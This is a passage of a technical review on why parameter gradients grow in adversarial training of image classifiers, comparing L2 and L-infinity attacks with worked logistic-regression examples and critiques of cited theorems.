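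Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, measured the length of the residual itself. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training, and compared the 10,000 hardest with the 10,000 easiest. After the learning rate was cut, the easy images had short residuals at all four training budgets (0, 2, 4 and 8 brightness levels), while the residuals of the hard images grew considerably with the budget.

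Lee and colleagues also compared clean images with their perturbed versions in the network trained at 8/255. The attack changed the residuals more for the hard images than for the easy ones. The weights are the same for both versions, so the perturbation itself must account for part of the increase.

Logistic regression shows why the gradients of hard images should grow by more. With a weight vector of length 1 and an L2 budget of 1, the attack lowers every margin by 1. Lowering a hard example's margin from 0.5 to −0.5 raises its residual from 0.38 to 0.62, while lowering an easy example's margin from 4 to 3 raises its residual only from 0.02 to 0.05.

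Lee and colleagues state a theorem of this kind for the whole gradient, including the length of the input. According to the theorem, an attack widens the gap between the gradient norms of a hard and an easy example. The argument is sound for the residual, but their conditions are not sufficient for the whole gradient, because a perturbation can also shorten the input. For example, with a single weight of 1, positive-class inputs of 0.7 and 10, and an attack budget of 0.6, all the conditions hold, yet the gap shrinks from 0.23 to 0.05.

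### How well the network fits the perturbed inputs

In standard training, a large network can bring nearly all its training residuals close to zero. In many adversarial training runs, the robust loss plausibly never gets that low, which is a common explanation for their large late gradients. But some networks fit the perturbed training images almost perfectly. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a Wide ResNet-28-10 trained at 8/255 without weight decay, data augmentation or dropout classified almost 100% of them correctly. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a VGG-19 misclassified only 0.02% of the perturbed training images, even with weight decay.

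A correct prediction can still leave a sizeable residual if the correct class scores only slightly higher than another. Xiao and colleagues measured the margin of each training example, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest other score. They compared a low percentile of these margins to focus on the examples closest to an error. Adversarially trained networks had smaller margins on perturbed images than standard networks had on clean ones. With two classes, for example, reducing the margin from 8 to 4 raises the wrong class's probability from 0.03% to 1.8%, which makes the residual more than 50 times as large even though the prediction is still correct.

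The average loss is also a poor guide to the average residual. Suppose again that there are two classes and that the average loss is 0.5. If every example has a loss of 0.5, the network gives the wrong class a probability of 0.39. If 5% of the examples have a loss of 10 and the rest have none, that probability averages only 0.05. The average residual is therefore about eight times as long in the first case.

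The gradients in Dabouei and colleagues' experiment grew after the learning rate was cut, and the residual does not easily explain why. In Lee and colleagues' runs, the network classified more of the hard perturbed images correctly after the cut, while its accuracy on the easy ones stayed the same. If the same happened in Dabouei and colleagues' runs, the average residual probably fell. The derivative of the scores with respect to the weights must then have grown by more than enough to compensate.

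BatchNorm is one possible reason. If BatchNorm follows a layer, halving the layer's weights leaves its normalised output unchanged but doubles its gradient. After a cut in the learning rate, weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, while the smaller gradient steps do less to increase their norm. The resulting growth in the gradient would also occur in standard training, but there the residuals fall quickly enough to hide it. None of the measurements above tests this explanation.

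### Larger weights

Xiao and colleagues also compared the weights of networks from adversarial and standard training. For each network, they multiplied together the Frobenius norms of all the layers (the Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights). They trained 88 VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and the product was consistently larger after adversarial training.

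Stronger weight decay did not remove the difference. Over a range of settings, the smallest product with adversarial training was 6.01 × 10¹², compared with 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training. The difference in each layer may be modest, because an increase of about 7% per layer is enough to triple the product in a 16-layer network.

Larger weights could make the gradient larger because backpropagation multiplies the signal by the weights of each layer it passes through. In a simple network with score abx, where a and b are weights, the derivative with respect to a is bx, so doubling b doubles the derivative. Xiao and colleagues did not measure gradients, and there are two reasons to doubt that the effect carries over to real networks.

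Larger weights don't necessarily produce larger gradients, for two reasons. First, when a layer is followed by BatchNorm, larger weights make its gradient smaller. Second, the product of the layers' weight norms is only an upper limit on how much a network amplifies a signal. In the networks where people have measured it, the scores of adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to the input, whereas they should be more sensitive if larger weights meant more amplification.

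The reason adversarial training leads to larger weights is also uncertain. Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that networks with small weights lack the capacity to fit the perturbed training images, but they say confirming this would take larger experiments. Their result does not contradict Kumano and colleagues' theory, in which weights shrink, because Xiao and colleagues measured networks at the end of training.

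### Disagreement between examples

Dabouei and colleagues interpret the higher variance as a sign that individual gradients are less aligned with their average, so that each update suits only some of the examples. But longer gradients raise the variance even if their directions stay the same. If every gradient became 2.4 times as long, the variance would rise by a factor of 5.6, whereas it rose by a factor of only 1.6 between standard training and adversarial training with a budget of 8/255.

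The gradients in standard training must also have been very unequal in length. The mean squared norm is at least as large as the variance, so the root-mean-square norm was at least √118.1, or 10.9, while the mean norm was only 4.25. There must have been a minority of very long gradients among many short ones, whether they came from unusual examples or from certain stages of training. In adversarial training at 10/255, the root-mean-square norm was at least 15.9 and the mean was 14.2, so the lengths need not have been very unequal. Adversarial training seems to have lengthened many ordinary gradients, which raises the mean norm a lot and the variance less.

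Dong and colleagues give more direct evidence of disagreement, though mostly under unusual conditions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with random labels, which forces a network to memorise each image separately. The gradients on the same data changed direction more from one epoch to the next in adversarial training than with TRADES. This disagreement over time can slow training, as can disagreement between examples.

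In a related test, Dong and colleagues gave 80% of the images random labels and compared 100 correctly labelled training images with 100 wrongly labelled ones. Early in standard training, the correctly labelled images had longer gradients, so they could steer the updates despite being a minority. In adversarial training, both groups had gradients of almost the same length. Dong and colleagues argue that the wrongly labelled images then outweighed the useful signal, and the network failed to learn.

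### Small input gradients and large parameter gradients

Adversarial training makes a network's output less sensitive to its input, which may seem to conflict with larger parameter gradients. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) measured this sensitivity in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, using ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. On test images, the gradient of the output with respect to the input had a much smaller average L1 norm after adversarial training, even with perturbation budgets so small that the networks were about as accurate on clean images as standard ones.

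But the input and parameter gradients can change in opposite directions. In logistic regression, the input gradient has norm s‖w‖ and the parameter gradient has norm s‖x‖, where s is the size of the residual. In the earlier example with x = (1, 0.5) and w = (2, −1), the input gradient has norm 0.41 and the parameter gradient 0.20 on the clean input. Dividing the weights by 10 makes the model less sensitive to its input but also less confident, so s rises from 0.18 to 0.46. The input gradient norm falls to 0.10, while the parameter gradient norm grows to 0.52.

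Within a single network, however, Dabouei and colleagues found a clear linear correlation between the two norms across 1,000 training examples. The correlation appeared in both standard and adversarial training and grew stronger as training went on. They use it to estimate parameter-gradient norms with less computation in an optimiser that limits each example's influence.

The residual explains at least part of this correlation, since it scales both gradients. In the logistic model, the parameter gradient is ‖x‖/‖w‖ times as long as the input gradient. With fixed weights, this ratio is nearly the same for all inputs of similar length, but in the example above it rises from 0.5 to 5 when the weights shrink. A correlation across examples in one network therefore does not mean that a network with smaller input gradients has smaller parameter gradients.

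### The perturbation or the weights?

Adversarial training could produce larger gradients because it evaluates them at perturbed inputs or because it reaches different weights. We can separate these effects by holding the weights fixed and comparing the gradients at the clean and perturbed inputs. Dong and colleagues derive a bound on the difference. If the parameter gradient changes by at most K per unit of perturbation, a perturbation of size at most ε changes it by a vector of length at most εK. By the triangle inequality, the gradient's norm also changes by at most εK.

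The bound allows the adversarial gradient to be larger or smaller than the clean one. If the clean gradient has norm 2 and εK is 1.5, the adversarial gradient can have any norm from 0.5 to 3.5. Increasing the perturbation budget ε allows a larger change but doesn't imply that the gradient grows.

Dong and colleagues also measured the difference vector. They split the robust loss into the clean loss and the extra loss that the attack adds, and compared the norms of their gradients over the first 1,000 updates with random labels. The extra gradient was larger relative to the clean gradient than the corresponding term in TRADES, and they conclude that it has a considerable effect on training. But a large extra gradient can lengthen or shorten the total gradient, depending on its direction. If the extra and clean gradients have equal length, the total can range from zero, when they point in opposite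 directions, to twice the length of the clean gradient, when they point the same way.

Lee and colleagues' comparison of clean and perturbed images is the clearest evidence that the perturbation itself matters, but it measures only the residual. A fuller test would compute the gradients for both kinds of image at the same weights and divide each by its residual. Any remaining difference in length would come from the derivative of the scores. Repeating this for a standard and an adversarially trained network would show how much the weights contribute.

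One experiment did intervene on the loss. With completely random labels, adversarial training with a perturbation budget of 8/255 failed to fit the CIFAR-10 training set, although standard training and TRADES both succeeded. Dong and colleagues tried larger networks, other optimisers and weaker attacks without success. Training succeeded with a budget of 1/255 but failed at 2/255. It also succeeded at 8/255 when they began with the clean loss and gradually replaced it with the robust loss.

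The last result rules out a lack of capacity, since the same network could fit the perturbed images once it had a better start. It also shows that the adversarial part of the gradient caused the problem early in training. But the gradual schedule changes the gradient's length, direction and stability at once, so the experiment does not isolate which of them was responsible.

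## L2 and L-infinity balls: how the norm changes the gradient

Most of the deep-network measurements in the previous section come from L-infinity attacks. An L2 attack spreads its perturbation differently over the input, so it gives a different parameter gradient at the same weights. In linear models we can compare the two exactly.

### A constant push and a proportional one

In logistic regression, the L-infinity attack adds εs sign(w) to the gradient, where s is the residual at the worst-case input. For an L2 ball, the worst perturbation is −εy w/‖w‖₂. The parameter gradient is therefore

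∇w = −s (y x − ε w/‖w‖₂), where s = σ(−(y w·x − ε‖w‖₂))

Both added terms move the weights towards zero. In an SGD step with learning rate η, the L-infinity term shrinks every nonzero weight by the same amount, ηεs, while the L2 term shrinks every weight by the same fraction, ηεs/‖w‖₂.

Suppose the weights are (1, 0.01) and ηεs is 0.001, and ignore the part of the gradient that comes from the data. After ten steps, either term has reduced the large weight to 0.99, but the L-infinity term has reduced the small weight to 0, while the L2 term has reduced it only to 0.0099.

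The added term has length εs for the L2 ball and εs√k for the L-infinity ball, where k is the number of nonzero weights. In a model with 100 nonzero weights, the L-infinity term is therefore ten times as long as the L2 term for the same ε and s.

### Which weights survive

The data push back, and training settles where the two forces balance. Let mⱼ be the average of y xⱼ over the training set, with each example weighted by its residual. It measures how much feature j helps on the examples that the model finds hard. If the best weights are finite and not all zero, the average gradient vanishes there, which gives

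- L-infinity: mⱼ = ε sign(wⱼ) for every nonzero weight, and |mⱼ| ≤ ε for every zero weight
- L2: m = ε w/‖w‖₂

Under L-infinity training, a feature can get a weight of exactly zero even if it has some predictive value, because the attack can cancel a weak feature without reducing how much it can change the others. Under L2 training, the weights are proportional to m, so a weight is zero only if mⱼ is exactly zero. An L2 attack has one budget for the whole input, so changing a weak feature leaves less for the strong ones.

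Xing and colleagues give formulas for the average robust loss of linear regression on Gaussian data under both attacks. Suppose two independent features have variance 1, the true weights are (1, 0.2), the noise has variance 1 and the attack budget is 0.3. Minimizing each formula gives weights of about (0.73, 0) for L-infinity and (0.74, 0.15) for L2. Training against the L2 attack therefore multiplies both true weights by about 0.74. Training against the L-infinity attack subtracts about 0.27 from the first weight and sets the second to zero because it is smaller than 0.27.

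The L2 shrinkage is uniform only when all features have the same variance. Xing and colleagues show that in general the best weights are those of ridge regression with some penalty κ, which multiplies the weight along a direction of variance λ by λ/(λ + κ). With κ = 0.5, a direction with variance 4 keeps 89% of its weight and one with variance 0.25 keeps 33%. The push toward zero is still proportional to the weight, but the same amount of shrinkage produces a larger opposing gradient from the data loss along high-variance directions.

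Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues saw the same pattern in the diabetes data, where L-infinity training gave sparse coefficients much like Lasso's. L2 training closely followed ridge regression, except at large budgets, where its coefficients became exactly zero, while ridge coefficients only approach zero as the penalty grows.

When a classifier can be robust on every training example, the loss has no minimum at finite weights, so the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. Feng and Paudice prove that gradient descent with any constant learning rate converges to the direction whose unit vector, measured in the L2 norm, has the largest robust margin. They study L-infinity attacks but say that most of their results extend to other norms. An L2 attack lowers the margin of every unit vector by ε, so the best direction is the same as in standard training. An L-infinity attack lowers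 the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which is smallest for unit vectors with a single nonzero weight.

One of their examples has two inputs, (0.5, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5), both in the positive class, and an L-infinity budget of 0.25. Standard training and L2 training with the same budget both tend towards the direction (0.89, 0.45). L-infinity training tends towards (1, 0), because the attack can erase the second feature of the first input. It converges very slowly, because the second weight never shrinks after the first step and only grows more slowly than the first. By their formula, the second weight would still be roughly a fifth the size of the first after a million steps. The comparison is still between vectors of equal L2 length, so the L-infinity solution differs from a pure L1 one. With a small enough budget, the L-infinity direction is close to the standard one.

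In a deep network, the dual norm applies to the input gradient, not to the weights, so L-infinity training does not necessarily make the weights sparse. When Xing and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity attack, adding an L1 penalty on the weights raised robust accuracy from 50.3% to 54.3%. We would expect a smaller gain if L-infinity training already had the same effect as an L1 penalty in deep networks.

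### The dimension factor

The same number ε describes very different perturbations in the two norms. For an input with d coordinates,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d ‖δ‖∞

A perturbation reaches the upper limit when it changes every coordinate by the full budget. For CIFAR-10, √3072 is about 55, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L2 length of 1.74, while the usual L2 budget is 0.5. The factor grows with resolution. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) makes the same conversion for 224 × 224 colour images, where a budget of only 3/255 allows an L2 length of about 4.6. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the inequality to extend proofs about L2 attacks to L-infinity attacks, with a radius up to √d times as large.

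A longer perturbation can raise the loss less than a shorter one if it points further from the direction in which the loss rises fastest. To first order, the L-infinity attack raises the loss by (8/255)‖g‖₁ and the L2 attack raises it by 0.5‖g‖₂, where g is the input gradient. If g were concentrated on a single value, the L2 attack would raise the loss 16 times as much as the L-infinity attack. If g were spread evenly over k values, the two attacks would be equal at k = 254, and the L-infinity attack would be stronger for larger k. If all 3,072 entries of g were normally distributed, the L-infinity attack would raise the loss 2.8 times as much as the L2 attack.

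The norm also affects the attack budget at which zero weights become optimal for a linear classifier. With two classes labelled y = ±1, this budget is the size of the average of y x, measured in the attack's norm. If all d coordinates of this average equal μ, the budget is μ for an L-infinity attack and √d·μ for an L2 attack.

For the same reason, training against one norm can leave a model vulnerable to attacks in the other. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues considered linear models that fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible L2 norm. Their bound on the extra test error from an L-infinity attack grows with the square root of the number of features.

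### Do L-infinity attacks reach the full length?

FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget unless the input gradient there is exactly zero. A multi-step attack can end up with a shorter perturbation if its steps point in different directions. Tsiligkaridis and Roberts (2020), in *Understanding and Increasing Efficiency of Frank-Wolfe Adversarial Training*, measured this with an attack based on the Frank-Wolfe algorithm. Each step finds the corner of the L-infinity ball that the current input gradient points to and moves the perturbation part of the way there, so the final perturbation is a weighted average of corners.

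If all the corners are the same, the perturbation has the maximum length, ε√d. Where the corners differ, their coordinates partly cancel, which makes the perturbation shorter. Averaging two corners gives 95% of the maximum length if they differ in a tenth of their coordinates, and 71% if they differ in half.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts ran 20 steps of this attack with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 networks of three architectures. The perturbations were close to the maximum length of 1.74 on adversarially trained networks and clearly shorter on standard ones. They warn that the comparison does not work for PGD, since PGD with a large step size reaches the maximum length on any network.

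If the corners hardly change from step to step, the attack ends near FGSM's point, ε sign(g), so the first-order term from the section on deep networks, εM sign(g), should use nearly the right perturbation direction. This stops being true during catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM training run, the Frank-Wolfe perturbations became shorter as robust accuracy fell, and this shortening appeared even with a two-step attack that fooled the network only 16% of the time.

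### Gradient norms at equal length

The earlier logistic regression, with w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5) and y = 1, can be used to separate the effect of the norm from the effect of the perturbation's length. An L-infinity attack with ε = 0.3 changes both coordinates by 0.3, so its L2 length is 0.3 × √2, or 0.424. The table compares this attack with two L2 attacks, one with ε = 0.3 and one with ε = 0.424.

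| | Standard | L-infinity, 0.3 | L2, 0.3 | L2, 0.424 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust margin | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.829 | 0.551 |
| Residual | 0.182 | 0.354 | 0.304 | 0.366 |
| Worst-case input | (1, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.8) | (0.73, 0.63) | (0.62, 0.69) |
| Length of that input | 1.118 | 1.063 | 0.968 | 0.928 |
| Added term | none | (0.106, −0.106) | (0.082, −0.041) | (0.139, −0.069) |
| Gradient norm | 0.204 | 0.377 | 0.294 | 0.339 |

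At the same ε, the L-infinity attack is stronger and, as we would expect, gives the larger gradient. When the two perturbations have the same length, the L2 attack is stronger, because no other perturbation of that length lowers the margin as much. It gives a larger residual (0.366 against 0.354) but a smaller gradient.

The reason is how each attack changes the input's length. An L2 attack moves the input straight towards the decision boundary, which shortens it unless the budget is more than twice the distance to the boundary. The L-infinity attack moves the input to a corner of the L-infinity ball, so the input also moves parallel to the boundary, and in this example that sideways movement lengthens it.

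The opposite can happen for another input. The input (0.2, −1.1) has the same length and margin as (1, 0.5), but lies on the other side of the weight vector. The standard gradient norm is again 0.204, and the two L2 attacks again give 0.294 and 0.339. The L-infinity attack moves the input to (−0.1, −0.8) and gives 0.286, which is smaller than for either L2 attack. So even in a linear model, neither norm gives larger gradients on every example, and the average over a dataset depends on how its inputs lie relative to the weights.

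### A direct measurement on CIFAR-10

Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Smoothness-weighted Adversarial Training for Multiple Perturbations with Its Stability Analysis*, compared the gradients of networks trained with L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks. An L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to the input, so L1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few pixels. They used a version of ResNet-18 and recorded the gradient norm of its last layer over the final three epochs (1,173 mini-batches) and the training loss over all 100 epochs.

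L-infinity training had larger gradients and a higher training loss than L2 training. L1 training had the largest and noisiest gradients, although its final loss was small.

The budgets were 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 0.03 for L-infinity. An L-infinity perturbation of 0.03 can have an L2 length of 1.66, more than three times the L2 budget, so the attacks were probably not equally strong. The paper's robust accuracies, which come from 128 test images, support this:

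| Training attack | Clean images | L2 attack | L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.7% | 61.7% | 39.8% |
| L-infinity | 84.9% | 53.9% | 46.9% |

Both networks did worse under the L-infinity attack, even the one trained against it. The difference was only nine images for the L-infinity network but 28 for the L2 network. Xing and colleagues also found lower accuracy with L-infinity when they tested WideResNets against the attacks they were trained on. Their L2 network reached 61.8% with a budget of 0.5, and their L-infinity network reached 50.3% with a budget of 8/255.

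A difference in attack strength could explain the whole difference in gradients between L2 and L-infinity training. A stronger attack leaves larger residuals, which raise the loss and also lengthen the last layer's gradients. To isolate the effect of the norm, we would need to choose L2 and L-infinity budgets that raise the loss by the same amount at the same weights, and then compare the gradients.

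Sampling noise may also affect the ranking, because these are mini-batch gradients. By the last three epochs, the learning rate was almost zero and the weights were barely moving, so the ranking could reflect how much the examples' gradients vary as well as how large they are.

The L1 result has a different problem. Xiao, Qin and colleagues explain that the loss was small because their L1 attack was inefficient and failed to find adversarial examples late in training. The L1-trained network classified about 90% of the images correctly under its own attack and none under the other two attacks. Its gradients therefore reflect a weak and erratic attack more than the L1 ball. The paper doesn't explain why these gradients were the largest even though the loss was small. One possible reason is that the last layer's activation vectors had larger norms.

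### An exact theory for L2 attacks

For L2 attacks on linear models, Sabelli follows SGD through all of training rather than examining the gradient at a single point. The theory assumes high-dimensional Gaussian inputs, an exact attack, and a new example at every step. Under these assumptions, the randomness averages out, and quantities such as the loss follow predictable curves.

The results are most explicit for least squares. Let R(w) be half the average squared error on clean inputs, e the root-mean-square error, and q = ‖w‖₂/e. The average robust gradient is

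(1 + 0.80εq) ∇R(w) + (ε² + 0.80ε/q) w

The number 0.80 is √(2/π), the average absolute value of a standard normal variable. It appears because the robust loss contains the average absolute error multiplied by ε‖w‖₂. By the product rule, the derivative of that term is the sum of a multiple of the standard gradient and a part that shrinks the weights.

The first bracket raises the effective learning rate to η(1 + 0.80εq). Dividing the second bracket by the first gives the strength of an equivalent ridge penalty. Both change with q during training. With ε = 0.3, suppose the weights have length 0.1 and the error is 1, as might happen early on. Then q is 0.1, the learning rate is only 2% higher than in standard training, and the ridge penalty is 2.4. If the weights later have length 1 and the error is 0.1, q is 10, the learning rate is 3.4 times as high as in standard training, and the penalty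 falls to 0.03. So adversarial training first acts like standard training with strong shrinkage and later, if the error becomes small, like standard training with large steps and little shrinkage.

Sabelli proves that ordinary least squares with this adaptive learning rate and penalty follows nearly the same path. The two processes have the same average update but slightly different noise. Over a fixed training time, their losses differ by at most a constant times 0.18ε², and the constant does not grow with the dimension. In simulations, the curves were close for several learning rates.

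When the labels have no noise and the learning rate is very small, the theory also predicts the final weights. If all features are independent with variance 1, the final weights equal the true weights for budgets up to 0.80, half the true weights at a budget of 1, and zero above 1.25. An L2 attack with a small budget can therefore change the gradient throughout training without changing the solution.

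SGD has more trouble reaching the best weights with a larger constant learning rate. In standard least squares without label noise, any learning rate below a fixed limit brings the weights closer to the solution at every step. In adversarial training, this limit shrinks to zero as the weights approach the best robust ones, so no constant learning rate guarantees that every step will bring them closer.

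Standard training has this guarantee because, without noise, every example has zero error at the solution, so the gradients shrink to zero. An attack creates an error on every example even at the best weights, as long as they are nonzero. At those weights the average gradient is zero but the individual gradients are not, so each step moves the weights away again. Label noise has the same effect in standard training. In the theory, SGD can still settle at a ridge solution that depends on the learning rate, and a smaller rate brings that solution closer to the best robust weights.

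### Why L-infinity training is harder in linear models

Sabelli has to exclude w = 0, where the L2 norm has a kink. The L1 norm has a kink wherever any single weight is zero, and L-infinity training drives many weights there, so gradient descent keeps meeting kinks near the solution. (The next section describes the resulting oscillation.)

A simulation by Xing and colleagues shows that even the single L2 kink can disrupt training. They trained a linear regression with ten features using an L2 budget of 3. For their data, zero weights are optimal at any budget above about 1.2, so the best solution lay on the kink, and the training loss kept fluctuating. The loss fell smoothly once they weakened the attack wherever the input gradient was small, which rounds off the kink.

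A smoothing parameter ξ controls how much the perturbation shrinks. The L2 version multiplies the whole perturbation by ‖g‖₂/√(‖g‖₂² + ξ²), while the L-infinity version multiplies each coordinate separately by |gⱼ|/(|gⱼ| + ξ). A larger ξ makes the loss smoother but the attack weaker.

In high dimensions, the L-infinity version is far more sensitive to ξ, because a single coordinate of the gradient is much smaller than the gradient's L2 norm. For an input gradient with 3,072 entries of 1/3072 each and ξ = 0.001, the L2 attack keeps 99.8% of its length, but the L-infinity attack keeps only 25%. Keeping 99% of the L-infinity attack's length would require a ξ about 300 times smaller.

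A smaller ξ slows training. In Xing and colleagues' convergence theorem for L2 attacks, the learning rate is proportional to ξ and the number of steps is inversely proportional to it. If the same rule held for L-infinity, the smaller ξ would require a learning rate 300 times lower and 300 times as many steps. Xing and colleagues conclude that L-infinity training is harder, but their argument relies on one way of smoothing the attack and does not prove that every method must be slower. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues also found that FGSM-style training of linear models was slow to reach an accurate solution, and they developed specialised algorithms to replace it.

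## Jumps in the gradient and the curvature of the loss

In adversarial training, a small weight change can make the parameter gradient jump if the weight crosses zero. In logistic regression with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and the input x = (1, 0.5), labelled +1, the attack at w = (2, 0.01) lowers both coordinates, giving the worst-case input (0.7, 0.2). The parameter gradient is then about (−0.14, −0.04). At w = (2, −0.01), the attack raises the second coordinate instead, so the worst-case input is (0.7, 0.8) and the gradient is about (−0.14, −0.16). The second entry is now four times as large, although the weight changed by only 0.02. In standard training, the gradient is about (−0.12, −0.06) at both points. An L2 attack with the same budget moves the worst-case input by only 0.003 between these two weight vectors.

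In a deep network, the worst-case input can also switch when one peak of the loss inside the perturbation ball rises above another. The two peaks are equally high at the switch, so the robust loss stays continuous while its gradient jumps.

### A bound on the jump

Liu and colleagues bound how much the gradient can change between two weight vectors. They assume that the loss is smooth, and they use two constants:

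- L_θθ is the most that the parameter gradient can change per unit of change in the weights, with the input held fixed.
- L_θx is the most that the parameter gradient can change per unit of change in the input, with the weights held fixed. The attack's norm measures the change in the input.

Writing φ for the average robust loss, their Proposition 2 gives

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ L_θθ ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2ε L_θx

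The proof bounds the change in the gradient from θ₁ to θ₂ in two steps. The first step changes the weights but keeps the old worst-case input, which gives the first term. The second step replaces that input with the new worst-case input. Both inputs lie in the same ball, so they are at most 2ε apart, which gives the second term. This term does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the bound allows the gradient to jump by up to 2εL_θx between almost identical weights.

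A one-weight example reaches this limit. The loss is log(1 + exp(θx)) with x = 1, so the robust loss is log(1 + exp(θ + ε|θ|)). Its slope is (1 − ε)/2 just below θ = 0 and (1 + ε)/2 just above, a jump of ε. At θ = 0, the derivative of the parameter gradient with respect to the input is L_θx = 1/2, so 2εL_θx also equals ε.

For L-infinity attacks, the bound is often loose. If the perturbation of one pixel out of thousands switches from −ε to +ε, the two worst-case inputs are 2ε apart in the L-infinity norm. The bound therefore allows the same size of jump in the gradient whether one pixel switches or all of them do.

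### How the worst-case input moves

Proposition 2 does not show that the gradient ever jumps. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that the proposition does not account for how the worst-case input depends on the weights. If that input moves by at most C per unit of change in the weights, the gradient changes by at most L_θθ + C·L_θx per unit, so it does not jump.

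For logistic regression, C can be calculated exactly. With an L2 attack, C is ε divided by the weight vector's smallest length, so the gradient is smooth as long as the weight vector stays away from zero. With an L-infinity attack, the perturbation stays the same as long as every weight keeps its sign. When a weight changes sign, the perturbation jumps, so no finite C works.

In a deep network, the worst-case input may lie strictly inside the ball, at a peak of the loss. If the loss curves downwards there with a curvature of at least c in every direction, then C is at most L_θx/c. A flat peak can move quickly as the weights change. For example, if the loss is θδ − cδ²/2, where θ is the weight and δ is the perturbation, the peak is at δ = θ/c, which moves ten times as fast when c is 0.1 as when c is 1. The robust loss is θ²/(2c), so its curvature with respect to the weight is also ten times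 as large.

Kanai and colleagues suggest that making the loss flatter in the input can make it more curved in the weights, which could explain why adversarial training is harder to optimise. But flattening may also reduce L_θx, which appears squared in their bound, so the net effect could be more or less curvature in the weights.

A similar result has been proved for worst-case inputs on the surface of an L2 ball. The proof method does not work for L-infinity because that norm is not smooth enough. This alone does not make the gradient jump, since a worst-case input at a corner of the L-infinity ball usually stays there when the weights change slightly. The smoothness results also assume that the attack keeps following the same local maximum of the loss. If it switches to another one, the gradient can jump under either norm.

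### What the bound implies late in training

Liu and colleagues use their bound to study SGD with a constant learning rate of 1/(L_θθ√T) over T steps. When the loss is smooth, standard training with this learning rate brings the average gradient norm towards zero as T grows. Their Theorem 2 gives a weaker guarantee for adversarial training. For large T and any γ of at least 2, it says that the probability of a gradient norm above γεL_θx is less than

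4 / (γ² − 2γ + 4)

The last step of the proof has an algebra error. Rearranging the preceding inequality correctly gives a probability of 4/(γ − 2)², which is below 1 only when γ is greater than 4. At γ = 6, this probability is 25%, while the printed formula gives 14%. The proof also treats the average norm of the mini-batch gradient as the norm of the full gradient, which is accurate only when sampling noise is small. With that approximation, the argument implies that the root-mean-square gradient norm is eventually at most 4εL_θx.

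The theorem gives only an upper limit, so it does not guarantee that the gradients in adversarial training vanish, but it does not prove that they persist either, although Liu and colleagues describe them as non-vanishing. In the one-weight example, either can happen, depending on the budget. With a budget of 0.6, the slope is positive on both sides of zero, so θ keeps decreasing and the gradient tends to zero. With a budget of 1.2, the slope is −0.1 on the left and 1.1 on the right, so the minimum is at the kink. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step from just right of zero takes the weight to about −0.11, and it returns in about ten small steps. The gradient does not shrink however long this continues.

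For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues add constants to the bound to account for kinks in the network itself. These kinks are also present in standard training (ε = 0), so the extended bound does not guarantee vanishing gradients there either. The evidence for large gradients late in training therefore comes from measurements rather than from this theorem.

### Moving the weights in two opposite directions

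To test whether the worst-case inputs change abruptly, Liu and colleagues moved the weights of trained networks a short distance a in opposite directions, to θ + av and θ − av. They attacked the training images at both points and computed the average cosine similarity between the two perturbations of each image.

When v was a random direction, the perturbations stayed very similar and the robust error did not change. When v was the direction in which the loss curves most sharply (the top eigenvector of the Hessian), the perturbations were much less similar and the robust error rose steeply. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

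For perturbations at the corners of an L-infinity ball, the cosine similarity is 1 minus twice the fraction of pixel values that switch sign, so a similarity of 0.8 means that a tenth of them have switched.

The result fits the idea that switching perturbations make the loss sharper, but does not establish it. In a network with millions of weights, a short step in a random direction hardly changes the outputs, so the perturbations are likely to change little. A step along the sharpest direction changes the outputs much more, and the perturbations could differ for that reason alone. A fairer comparison would choose the two step lengths so that the clean outputs change by the same amount. Much smaller steps would also be needed to distinguish a jump in the perturbations from a fast but continuous change.

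### Large steps in logistic regression

We can make exact statements about how these jumps affect training in logistic regression with an L-infinity attack. Feng and Paudice study full-batch gradient descent on data that some linear classifier can classify robustly. Any constant learning rate then leads to the direction with the largest robust margin, as explained in the section on norms.

Li and colleagues proved this convergence earlier, but only for learning rates that are exponentially small in the number of features. Feng and Paudice also show that after t steps the error in the direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, while Li and colleagues' bound was of order 1/√(ln t). Ignoring constant factors, the new bound falls from 0.19 after a million steps to 0.12 after a trillion, and the old one falls from 0.27 to 0.19. The error shrinks at the new rate on the two-input example from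 the section on norms, so no better rate can hold for all data.

The proof splits the weight vector into a part along the best direction and a part perpendicular to it. The first part grows at least as fast as ln t. It grows slowly because each gain in the margin shrinks the residual, which makes the next step smaller. The perpendicular part grows no faster than ln ln t, so its share of the whole vector tends to zero.

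On any one dataset, the robust loss eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, but this decline can take arbitrarily long to begin, depending on the data. For any budget ε between 0 and 2 and any number of steps T above 64/ε, Feng and Paudice construct a dataset on which the loss after T steps is still above a constant that depends only on ε. This holds for any constant learning rate. If training continues indefinitely, the loss rises infinitely many times.

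Standard logistic regression on separable data behaves much better with a large learning rate. The loss may rise at first, but after some point it falls at every step. A learning rate proportional to T can bring the loss after T steps down to roughly 1/T².

### One large feature and many small ones

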